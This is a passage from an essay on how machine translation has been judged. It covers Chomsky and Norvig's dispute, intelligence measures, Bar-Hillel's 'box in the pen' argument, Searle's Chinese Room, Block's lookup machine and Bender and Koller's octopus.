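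Church and Hovy suggested an even more modest tool, which would print English equivalents under the main words of a French email. Using word translations learned from Canadian parliamentary records, it would gloss "le nom de sa société" ("the name of his company") with "behalf" and "society". They thought even this might help readers with weak French.

People can measure a system's usefulness without agreeing on what intelligence is, but a developer can choose the use that makes the system look best. Church and Hovy warned that "there is a fine line between realism and fraud," citing the Georgetown-IBM demonstration of 1954, which translated a small prepared text. Ten years later, ALPAC found the 1954 samples more readable than the output of four systems working on text that nobody had prepared for them. Church and Hovy therefore wanted a good application to be useful and also to move the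 field towards a sensible long-term goal, but usefulness does not determine what that goal should be.

Mitchell makes a similar objection to how statistical translation came to look successful. In late 1991 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began funding three translation teams, including IBM's. It set out to evaluate their algorithms directly instead of their usefulness in a translator's office. George Doddington, who ran the programme, thought that involving people would make differences between the algorithms harder to see. Mitchell argues that such tests compared machines with other machines, and that developers expected users to learn to cope with the poor output. She is right that the tests could not establish whether the output was fit for use. But Doddington's concern was reasonable, because a skilled translator can turn two very different drafts into the same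 finished text, so anyone choosing between methods has to compare the drafts.

### Chomsky's complaint

Noam Chomsky accepts that statistical methods have practical uses but doesn't think this makes them good science. At a 2011 symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about the turn towards probabilities learned from masses of data. According to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky said that there had been some successes and a lot of failures, and that the successes he knew of combined statistics with fundamental properties of language.

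His example was how children pick out words from a stream of speech. In 1955 he had assumed that they could do this using probability alone, because the next sound is fairly easy to predict within a word and hard to predict at the end of one. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It works much better with the added assumption that each word has a single peak of stress.

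Chomsky said that other statistical work succeeds only in a peculiar sense, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data", which he considered new in the history of science. In his example, someone could film bees swarming, analyse the tapes, and predict the next swarm better than any bee scientist. Bee scientists wouldn't care, he argued, because they aren't trying to predict swarms. Similarly, with enough film of the view from an office window, someone could predict what will blow past next better than a physics department could. But physicists study balls rolling down frictionless planes, which don't exist in nature, because they want to find the underlying laws.

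Chomsky expanded on this in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, an interview with Katz (2012). Better statistics can approximate the archives of *The Wall Street Journal* more and more closely, he said, "but you learn nothing about the language". He gave the sentence "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim" as an example of what there is to learn. "Instinctively" goes with "swim", even though "fly" is nearer and would make more sense. Finding the nearest verb would be a much easier computation, but according to Chomsky no language uses it. He wants a theory that explains why, and a program could handle every such sentence correctly without providing one.

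### Norvig's reply

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, splits Chomsky's position into five claims and answers each in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He had worked on language with logical rules for about 14 years before he switched to probabilities.

Norvig disputes the claim that engineering success is irrelevant to science, arguing that success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. This is reasonable, but success doesn't show which part of the model is right. For example, IBM's backwards formula worked, though its inventors never supposed that people translate that way.

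Chomsky has compared merely gathering facts to collecting butterflies. Norvig answers that science has always consisted largely of gathering facts. To check, he read the titles and abstracts in an issue of *Science* and an issue of *Cell*, and looked at the 2010 Nobel prizes. He judged that they were all more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight, but admitted he might be biased. The one abstract he discusses, picked at random, is about better electrodes for light-emitting displays. That is engineering, so it is poor evidence about what scientists want from a theory of nature.

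The third complaint is that nobody can understand a model made of billions of numbers. Norvig agrees that reading the numbers is hopeless, but says researchers can study where the model fails and how it improves with more data. He acknowledges that such a model may not provide a concise explanation, and uses English spelling as an example. In a trillion words of English, the rule "i before e" holds 79 percent of the time. Adding "except after c" lowers this to 75 percent, because of words like "science" and "species". A large table of letter sequences could be far more accurate than either rule, but would not concisely explain how English spelling works.

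Norvig's other example is counting the handshakes when up to nine Supreme Court justices all greet one another. One can calculate the number with the formula n(n − 1)/2 or look it up in a table with ten entries. Norvig says these are the same theory because they give the same answers, so any preference between them must rest on something else. He also says the formula is more useful if Congress adds a tenth justice. That concession helps Chomsky, because people want explanations partly to cover cases that nobody has counted yet.

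Norvig has a stronger case against the fourth claim, that statistical models work in completely the wrong way. Chomsky had argued against sentence probabilities on the grounds that any new sentence must have a probability of zero, but smoothing gives unseen sentences a nonzero probability. In 1957 Chomsky had also pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse are not, although nobody had ever encountered either. Fernando Pereira trained a statistical model on newspaper text in 2001 and found the grammatical version 200,000 times more probable. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model, using only books published between 1800 and 1954 to exclude Chomsky's own sentence, and still found the grammatical version about 10,000 times more probable.

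One of Chomsky's objections holds against n-gram models. English requires "I never fiddle" but "she never fiddles", and a speaker can insert any number of "evers" after "never". With enough of them, the subject falls outside the string of words the model considers when it predicts the verb. Norvig agrees, but replies that the objection applies only to that type of model. Probabilities can also be assigned to the branches of a grammatical tree, where the subject and verb stay close together. He adds that Chomsky thinks mostly about speakers, who know what they mean, while listeners have to infer the meaning from a noisy signal, which is a problem of probability.

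The last claim is that statistical learners cannot acquire a language, and that much of language must therefore be innate. People who say this often rely on E. M. Gold's 1967 proof that, for some large families of formal languages, no method guarantees that a learner who hears only example sentences will identify the right language. Norvig objects that children never have to identify the one right language. In 1969, J. J. Horning showed that a learner can identify probabilistic grammars of the same kind to within an arbitrarily small error. Norvig agrees that people have some innate capacity for language, but says that nobody knows whether it is specific to language.

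Norvig thinks these arguments reflect a division that the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001. In the data modelling culture, which Breiman said included 98 percent of statisticians, a researcher assumes that nature follows a fairly simple model, such as a straight line, and uses data to estimate its few unknown numbers. In the algorithmic modelling culture, a researcher looks for any function that predicts new cases well, however complicated, and doesn't expect its form to resemble the process in nature. Breiman objected that the first culture's conclusions are about the model, so they may be wrong if the model fits nature badly. Several different models may also fit the same data about equally well. By this account, Chomsky keeps the simple model and gives up on fitting the data, while the builders of translation systems give up the simple model to fit the data.

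Norvig weakens his case a little by comparing Chomsky to Bill O'Reilly, a television host who had said that nobody can explain the tides. Laplace explained them in the 1770s with equations for the pull of the sun and moon. Chomsky is asking for exactly this sort of theory, and a statistical table of past tides would not have provided it.

### Bees and impossible languages

Some linguists sided with Norvig. Mark Liberman, who took courses from Chomsky as a student, looked into the history of bee research in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel prize for work on how bees communicate, distrusted elaborate laboratory experiments. A distinguished colleague had used them to conclude that bees were colour-blind, and von Frisch knew from watching bees among flowers that this was wrong. He and his student Martin Lindauer recorded bees' behaviour in great detail,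 and Lindauer compiled one bee's activities for each of the 25 days of its life. When researchers later used radar to track how bees followed directions to food, they had data on only 17 bees. Liberman suspects the researchers would have been delighted to have millions. A reader of the post added that Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's many observations, and that Newton explained those laws only later.

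Chomsky is therefore wrong that scientists have no use for large bodies of raw observation. He can still reply that Kepler's laws were short and that the purpose of the observations was to arrive at Newton's theory. Kay made a more specific criticism in a 2005 speech, which Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* reprints in part. He said that resolving an ambiguity usually requires knowledge of the world, and that counts of neighbouring words are a substitute for this knowledge. He called them an "ignorance model", acceptable as a stopgap but "pathetically inadequate" for the purpose.

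Both sides could test their claims on large language models. In 2023, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that such models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They meant that a model would learn a real language no more readily than one no child could acquire, and so could not help explain why human languages are the way they are. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) created impossible languages by altering English text, in some cases by shuffling the words, and trained small versions of GPT-2 on them. The models struggled with these languages and needed less training to become good at predicting the next word in ordinary English.

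The result contradicts the flat claim, at least for models of this kind, but it doesn't show that the models have the same limits as children. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that the hardest of these languages were random shuffles, which are difficult because they are random, and that the models did learn some of the others. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) notes that GPT-2 isn't a neutral choice, since it already favours patterns among nearby words.

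A fairer test would use a language that is perfectly regular but relies on counting positions, which Chomsky says no human language does. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports experiments with such languages, and models again handled them differently from natural ones. But Chomsky told Katz about an experiment in which people learned an invented language that marks negation at the third word, apparently by treating it as a puzzle and without using the brain's usual language areas. If people differ from machines in this use of a separate process, comparing how quickly a model learns two languages may not detect the difference.

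These experiments support Norvig's suggestion that scientists can learn from a model without reading its parameters. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald made a similar argument in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). Their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), rejects two assumptions: that language models cannot be linguistically competent because they learn from strings of words, as the old n-gram models did, and that the models of 2026 are as informative as such models will ever be. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, goes further and calls it self-serving to judge the models by how well they conform to one school's theory of language. That criticism is fair if the theory itself is in dispute, but Chomsky's basic demand still applies, because a model's ability to use language well still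 has to be explained.

### Thinking the way people do

Many founders of AI hoped to learn how people think by building machines that think. In *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, Hayes (2012) asks whether the field has strayed from this path or found a better one, and his clearest example is checkers. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that worked through goals and subgoals and learned from its wins and losses. Samuel wanted the program to reveal something about learning, and it was soon beating him.

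The checkers program Chinook, which a Canadian team under Jonathan Schaeffer began in 1989, had no hierarchy of goals. By 1994 it looked at least 19 moves ahead and had a table with the outcome of all 443,748,401,247 positions with eight or fewer pieces. It became world champion that year, when Marion Tinsley withdrew from their match because of illness. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Schaeffer thought the main lesson was that brute-force search could produce excellent play with very little knowledge of the game.

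Hayes sees the same pattern in translation. In the early 1970s, Wilks wrote a program to imitate a human translator's mental steps, but it never got past a prototype. By 2012, Google and Microsoft were using the statistical method in their translation services. Hayes gave Google the French proverb "Chat échaudé craint l'eau froide" and got "A scalded cat fears cold water", which his French teacher would have marked correct. He was tempted to say that the computer had solved the problem but missed the point, because a good translator might have chosen an English proverb such as "Once burned, twice shy".

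But Hayes also doubts that people are so different. Children learn their first language from hearing it rather than from dictionaries and grammar books, and this is closer in spirit to statistics than to rules. A system can therefore resemble people in how it learns but not in how it does the task, or the other way round, though Samuel's program at least resembled people in both. This possible mismatch makes likeness to people an awkward standard, and nobody knows enough about how people translate to apply it with confidence. Hayes thinks taking human thought as the model has been less fruitful so far. He thinks the founders' questions remain unanswered but no longer seem urgent, and he finds it perplexing that such shallow methods work so well.

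### Generality and efficient learning

Hayes quotes another complaint from Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, who said in the 1990s that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". This is a demand for generality. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned it into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

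Here π is the agent, which is any rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is any situation that a computer program could simulate and that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) measures how complicated the environment is by the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about one millionth. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum of the weighted rewards.

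An agent can score well only by succeeding in many different environments, and the formula doesn't refer to human beings or to how the agent works inside. Its main practical defect is that no program can calculate K for every environment. K also depends on the choice of programming language, and the formula ignores how much computing the agent needs. The weights are also a problem, because an environment that rewards good translation has to specify which English sentences match which French ones, and that would take an extremely long program. Its weight would be practically zero, so a perfect translator would get almost no credit for translating. People who care about general AI usually have in mind the tasks that people do, and nearly all of those are complicated.

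François Chollet, then at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring skill at all. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, and the result may be useless for anything else. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the details, the score for each task depends on a ratio:

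difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

In Chollet's formula for intelligence, the numerator is larger when the new situations differ more from those the system has met. The denominator counts what the system knew at the start and what it has since had the chance to learn. The score is an average over a chosen range of tasks, and Chollet deliberately chose human ones. If two programs start with the same knowledge and come to play a new game equally well, the one that needed ten practice games is more intelligent by this measure than the one that needed ten million.

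This avoids the weakness of Legg and Hutter's weights, but the quantities in the ratio are also very hard to measure. When a large language model learns a new task from three examples, it isn't obvious how to count the text it was trained on. If the text counts as experience, the model has had more of it than a person could read in many lifetimes. If it counts as prior knowledge, one also has to decide how much prior knowledge people get from evolution. Someone who needs a contract translated also has no reason to care how many sentences the program learned from.

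### Moving the target

AI researchers have long complained that a task stops counting as intelligent once a machine can do it, a pattern they call the AI effect. In her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck described critics responding to each new achievement by saying that it wasn't really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet, which means that nothing a machine has done can count as intelligent.

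Sometimes, though, a machine's success shows that the test was a poor one. People took checkers as a sign of intelligence because human players need foresight and experience to win. Chinook won with a fast search and a table of several hundred billion positions, so winning did not require the abilities people had thought it did. It was then reasonable to drop checkers as a test, because critics could point to something in how the program worked, and the original reason for choosing the test no longer applied.

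Critics shift the standard unfairly when they keep their verdict and change only the reason for it. For example, a critic might say that no machine can translate well without understanding, then, once machines translate well, say that translation never needed understanding. The second claim may be true, but it means the first was wrong, and the critic should admit that before proposing another test. It also helps if critics say in advance what would change their minds and are willing to apply the new test to people too.

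The charge does not apply to Chomsky. Liberman, who disagrees with him, confirms that Chomsky has held the same view of statistical models since the 1950s. He never said that a good enough prediction would satisfy him.

Supporters of a method can also move the target by lowering it. Church and Hovy approved of how speech researchers had made it acceptable to report results on very narrow tasks, far below what people can do. An earlier speech program, Harpy, had met all its official goals in the 1970s, but funding collapsed because the sponsors had hoped for a breakthrough. Modest targets are sensible for a research programme, but they become misleading when someone later presents the results as progress towards a much larger goal that nobody tested.

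### Five verdicts on Candide

IBM's Candide shows how much the standards can differ. Its usefulness was unproven. In 1992 IBM showed no sign of planning a product, and Wilks, according to Whitecomb, still rated the older Systran above Candide. The group's best evidence was the saving in keystrokes from its 1990 test. Church and Hovy quoted this result but added that some researchers doubted whether keystrokes had much to do with usefulness. By Church and Hovy's reasoning, the answer would depend on whether Candide's customers were translators, who would have to correct its output, or readers in a hurry.

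Candide explained little about French or English, and IBM couldn't tell which of its added grammatical steps had improved the translations. Candide revealed more about learning. Before the IBM work, nobody knew how much of a bilingual dictionary a program could recover from paired sentences alone, though the 1988 reviewer had assumed the question was settled. Norvig would probably count this result as a discovery about language, but Chomsky would not.

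Candide fails the standard of human likeness on method because its formula works backwards. It does slightly better on learning, because it learned its vocabulary from examples. But children don't learn from bilingual parliamentary records, and they connect words with things as well as with other words.

Candide was also an inefficient learner. Even with years of parliamentary records to learn from, it needed people to supply French verb tables. Those tables improved the system without any more text, but Chollet's measure would discount that gain because the tables count as prior knowledge.

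Candide was hardly general at all. It translated French into English and could do nothing else, not even translate English into French without another round of training. Its method was more general. It came from speech recognition and would later work for Chinese and Finnish too. Anyone who judges Candide as a program will see another of Minsky's dumb specialists, but Mercer was judging the method, which could be reused to build such programs wherever there was enough text.

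## Arguments that good translation requires understanding

In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that machines would never achieve fully automatic, high-quality translation, and he believed he could almost prove it. By high quality he meant the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. In June 1952 Bar-Hillel, a logician then at MIT, was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spent three million dollars a year. He visited nearly all the American research groups that autumn and concluded that many of them were pursuing this unattainable goal.

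### The box in the pen

The proof is a short appendix, Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen," the story continues, and John is very happy. Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or a playpen. His argument runs as follows:

- To translate the sentence, one has to know which kind of pen it is, because other languages have different words for the two.
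- Grammar and neighbouring words do not settle the matter. Readers settle it by knowing that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.
- A machine could have such knowledge only if people supplied it with a "universal encyclopedia", which is impossible.
- Therefore no machine can translate such sentences reliably, and none will equal a qualified translator.

Bar-Hillel thought the encyclopedia impossible because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all. He could imagine a machine making the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

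Weaver had thought that enough words on either side would reveal any word's meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure. A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing tool because "inkstand" is nearby gets the first sentence right and the second wrong, although both contain the same words.

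Bar-Hillel's example was circulating before it appeared in print, and in May 1959 Ellis tried it on people. In *Human Translateability Test*, Ellis (1959) read the box sentence and the inkstand sentence to four Britons and four Americans. Without the story, they protested that the sentences made no sense or asked what sort of pen it was. After hearing the story, all eight said that the box was in a playpen. But one of them objected that a boy old enough for a toy box is too old for a playpen, and the discussion also raised the possibility that John lived on a farm and the pen was for pigs. Ellis concluded that the test was unfair. The example was certainly poorly chosen, but the objections support Bar-Hillel's main point, because people raised them by thinking about children and farms.

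Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, thinks the frequency doesn't matter on a narrow reading of the argument, because a translation isn't fully automatic if a person has to correct even one sentence. That standard is higher than Bar-Hillel's own, since he was comparing machines with average translators, who also make mistakes. By his standard, the frequency matters a great deal and has to be measured.

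The broader reading of Bar-Hillel's argument is that machines will never translate well. He meant this, since he wrote of "no existing or imaginable program", and Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated that machine quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators". Macklovitch judged in 1995 that events had largely confirmed Bar-Hillel's view. He knew of no estimate that put machine translation's market share above 5 percent, and programs that could reason about the world did so only in toy domains.

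The premise that people would have to supply the knowledge failed. Nobody has written the universal encyclopedia, yet a chatbot can explain that a toy box won't fit inside a fountain pen, because its training text contains many descriptions of people putting pens in boxes and children in playpens. The premise that translators need such knowledge has held up much better. Macklovitch found that everyone in the field accepted it by 1995.

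Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that full automation with high accuracy would need storage for trillions of bits, machines that improved by learning, or some combination of the two. In his 1960 survey he called the goal unattainable altogether, but he also wrote that machines which cannot learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never translate consistently well, which seems to leave room for machines that can. A neural network with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, and it learns those numbers. The match with his figure is partly luck, but he had correctly identified storage and learning as what was needed, though he left them out of his proof.

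Even so, progress on such sentences was slow. In *The Box is in the Pen*, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the neural translation systems of the time on a set of sentences named after the example, and the best system got 60.1 percent right. *You, human* (Farrell, 2024) describes a professional translator's 2024 test of the original story in Italian. GPT-4 translated "pen" as "penna", a writing pen, while Google Translate and DeepL used "recinto", an enclosure such as a sheep pen. Newer systems have since replaced all of these.

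One of Bar-Hillel's warnings has held up better than his proof. Some researchers wanted programs to print the most frequent translation of an ambiguous word, and were willing to get, say, 5 percent of sentences wrong. He thought this was dangerous because the output would be smooth and grammatical, so readers would have few clues that it contained errors. He preferred clumsy output that listed the alternatives and let a person choose.

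### Stone soup

Thirty years later Yorick Wilks, who had spent much of his career building programs that represent meaning, argued against IBM's statistical approach. His paper *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994) takes its title partly from a folk tale in which a traveller offers to make soup from a stone and gets the villagers to add everything that gives it flavour. By his account, IBM's purely statistical system stalled at translating about 40 percent of sentences acceptably. He wrote that the group then added verb tables, word senses and an intermediate representation, all taken from the kind of research it had been mocking, and that only these additions raised the score. Wilks concluded that pure statistics has a natural limit well below usable translation.

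IBM's comparison of its two systems is consistent with his account of what happened, since the added steps improved the translations without any new text. For the same reason, it couldn't show what effect more text or a better statistical model would have had.

One of Wilks's reasons for thinking the ceiling was permanent was that European languages are about 50 percent redundant, meaning that a person guessing an unknown sentence word by word needs to be told only about half the words. He suspected that statistics could exploit this redundancy and nothing more, which would explain why IBM got 40 to 50 percent of its sentences right. But the redundancy figure is about words, while IBM's score counted whole sentences. A program with an even chance of getting each word right would get a whole ten-word sentence right about once in 1,000 tries (0.5^10). To get 40 percent of ten-word sentences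 right, it would need to get about 91 percent of words right.

He also asked how IBM could exceed 80 percent when, as he understood it, only 80 percent of its alignments were correct. But errors in the training data don't necessarily produce errors in the translations. If "maison" is aligned with "house" four times out of five, and the remaining matches are scattered over dozens of other words, "house" is still by far the most likely translation. His third reason was an analogy with searching for documents, an easier task at which statistical methods had improved quickly and then generally stayed below 80 percent for decades. This analogy may be a good reason for caution, but it can't establish a limit for translation.

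Wilks's best argument was that every language has connections that span more than the three words of a trigram, and IBM agreed. He added that even a four-word model would take too much computing, which was plausible when a ten-word sentence already took an hour.

Wilks used a sentence of his own from 1975 as a hard case: "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". In Spanish, "several" is "varios" if soldiers fell and "varias" if women did, and a reader chooses the women because people who are shot at tend to fall. Wilks could not imagine any serious statistical method getting this right. He also could not imagine one keeping track of a 1982 newspaper report on an attack on the Pope, in which "a Spanish priest", "a man armed with a bayonet" and "the Spaniard" are all the same person. A translator needs to know this, since "the Spaniard" may sound wrong in a Spanish newspaper.

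Wilks saw a weakness in his own argument, because any regularity, including the tendency of shot people to fall, will leave statistical traces in a large enough collection of text. He answered that this was true but useless, since nobody could collect that much text or do that much computation. "If there could be 75,000-word-long Markov chains", he wrote, generating whole novels would be trivial. A Markov chain here is a program that picks each word based on a fixed number of preceding words, which is two in a trigram model. He also found it hard to imagine summarising a text or answering questions about it by pure statistics.

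Large language models do both, and many can take in more than 75,000 words at once. Such a model predicts the next word from a limited stretch of earlier text, so it is technically a Markov chain of the length that Wilks gave as an absurd example. He was right that nobody could build one by counting. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^300,000 possible sequences of 75,000 words, and practically none has ever occurred. A neural network doesn't need a count for each sequence because it uses the same formula to calculate the probabilities for all of them.

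Wilks was right about trigrams, and right that IBM's next improvements came from linguistics. But he mistook the limits of counting short strings for the limits of learning from text. He did allow that a system might start from statistics and derive the structures it needed, and he even worried that the rules and representations his colleagues cherished might be "just fluff". Output quality alone can't show whether today's networks have derived such structures, because that depends on what goes on inside them.

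### The Chinese Room

Wilks called IBM's approach a "French Room", meaning that it translated without any understanding, or even the knowledge that the language was French. He was alluding to a thought experiment by John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because the researchers had given it information about restaurants. Searle argued that Schank's programs understood nothing, even though they had a little of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought machines must lack.

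John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but he uses the rules to choose which shapes to send out in response to the shapes that come in, and people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses the reasoning into two premises. The first is that if programs can produce understanding, then anything that runs the right program for Chinese thereby understands Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese. The conclusion is that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

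Anatoly Mickevich's Russian science fiction story "The Game" had used translation to make nearly the same point in 1961. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Mickevich, who wrote as A. Dneprov, was a physics graduate who had worked in Soviet military intelligence, according to hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle’s 1980 discussion* (2018).

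The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the room. The whole system, with its rulebook and scratch paper, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a brain can understand English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

David Cole and others think this answer overlooks who is speaking. If someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will not be Searle's or reflect his memories or opinions. So if anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance of the language proves nothing about that other mind. This is a good reply, but it only answers the argument and gives no reason to believe that the other mind exists.

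Other critics grant that the room understands nothing and propose to change it. One proposal is to give the computer cameras and arms, so that it could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, as a child does. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless numerals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of link between word and thing, which leaves open whether another kind would work. Another proposal is to simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined doing this with water pipes and valves, and thought it obvious that the pipes would understand nothing.

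That verdict, like the original one, depends on intuition. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared it to the reasoning of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The waves are there, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Searle's room is slower than most readers probably imagine. A network with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic steps for each word piece, so a person doing one step a second would take more than 6,000 years to produce the first. Few people have reliable intuitions about what such a process could amount to. But slowness isn't evidence of understanding, so this objection weakens Searle's premise without refuting it.

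Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that large language models have fatally undermined Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. The experiment's rulebook does look dated, because no programmer writes a network's rules. But Searle's argument doesn't depend on what the rules are. He could carry out a network's multiplications by hand like any other instructions and, by his own account, would learn no Chinese from them.

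Searle used "understanding" to mean knowing what the words are about, and in later work he tied this closely to consciousness. He granted that the room's answers were perfect, so no improvement in translation can count against his argument. Critics see this as a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if a system uses language as well as people do in every situation, "real" understanding becomes undetectable and adds nothing to what we use language for. Buyers of translations can reasonably ignore Searle's question for this reason, but understanding may still exist even if it is hard to detect.

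### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block sided with the system as a whole against Searle, but he argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He described a machine that contains every sensible conversation up to a certain length, all listed in advance by programmers. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line from it. It could converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence had been the programmers'.

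The translator's version would be a table of every sentence paired with its translation. Block needed his machine to be possible only in principle, and a rough count shows how far it is from being possible in practice. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of 20-word strings is

10,000^20 = 10^80

which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all these strings are gibberish, so suppose that at each point in a sentence only ten words, on average, could sensibly come next. That leaves 10^20 sentences. Eight billion people, each writing one per second, would need about 400 years to write them all down. A training text of ten trillion words has room for only 500 billion sentences of 20 words, so even if it never repeated itself it would contain one in every 200 million.

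A system that regularly translates new sentences correctly cannot be looking them up, so it must generalise from the sentences it learned from. This argument doesn't show how deeply the system generalises. IBM's first models generalised by reusing single words, and phrase-based systems by reusing short sequences of words, but neither used facts about the world, such as the size of a toy box. The argument also assumes that the sentences really are new. Much everyday text repeats or nearly repeats something already written, and a system with a large memory can translate such text well while generalising very little.

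Searle thought that no program could be enough for understanding, however it worked, but Block objected only to programs that work in one particular way. Researchers can therefore examine a system's internal workings to find out whether Block's objection applies to it.

### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a related argument to language models. Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguishes form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between those forms and something outside language, including what a speaker intends. Because a language model's training text contains only form, they concluded that a system trained on nothing else has no way to learn meaning.

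They illustrated this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one of the two will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, it can send back congratulations, though it couldn't build one. But when the islander reports being chased by a bear, with only some sticks to hand, and asks what to do, the octopus can't give any useful advice.

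The story contains a prediction as well as a thesis about meaning, and the prediction has not held up well. A current chatbot will give sensible advice about the bear, because it was trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, including many accounts by people who have met bears. The octopus seems to have failed because it had too little text, and a castaway who had never heard of bears would do little better.

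If meaning is by definition a relation between language and something outside it, text alone leaves that relation out. This argument doesn't depend on the bear example, so critics have attacked either the definition or the claim that text is cut off from the world.

For translation, the obvious reply is that parallel text supplies the meaning. Mercer took the French side of Hansard to be the meaning of the English side. A sentence pair does show that two sentences have the same meaning, but not what that meaning is, as readers of Knight's Centauri exercise find out. Knowing that two sentences mean the same thing is often enough for a translator, but not when a sentence has two possible meanings and only the facts decide between them.

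Text also describes the world, and the descriptions constrain one another. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues examined how far this can go in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They imagined a learner that sees expressions in a formal language, along with assertions that two of them are equal, such as "2 + 3 = 5". If every expression always has the same value, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent from enough assertions. They proved that this can become impossible for any program if an expression's value can change with its context, as the reference of "she" does. English has many such expressions, so the result seems to favour Bender and Koller. But the proof concerns perfect success on the worst cases, which people don't achieve either. For example, Ellis's eight listeners all settled on a playpen, though the story leaves a pig-pen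 possible.

Another reply is that words keep their connection to the world when they pass from one user to the next. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extended this argument to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). People used the words in a training text to talk about things, and this history may be enough for the model's words to refer to those things too. The octopus, too, was reading messages about real coconuts. If this reply works, it shows only that the words refer, since a person can refer to elms while knowing almost nothing about them.

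In *Machine Translation: Early Criticisms Revisited*, Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024) follow Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that how people use words matters more than what the words stand for. They think statistical methods come closest to this idea because they pick up regularities in use. In "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her", for example, the word "football" makes it likely that "duck" is a verb. But in Wittgenstein's own example, a builder calls for stones and an assistant brings them, so use includes actions as well as words, and text records only the words.

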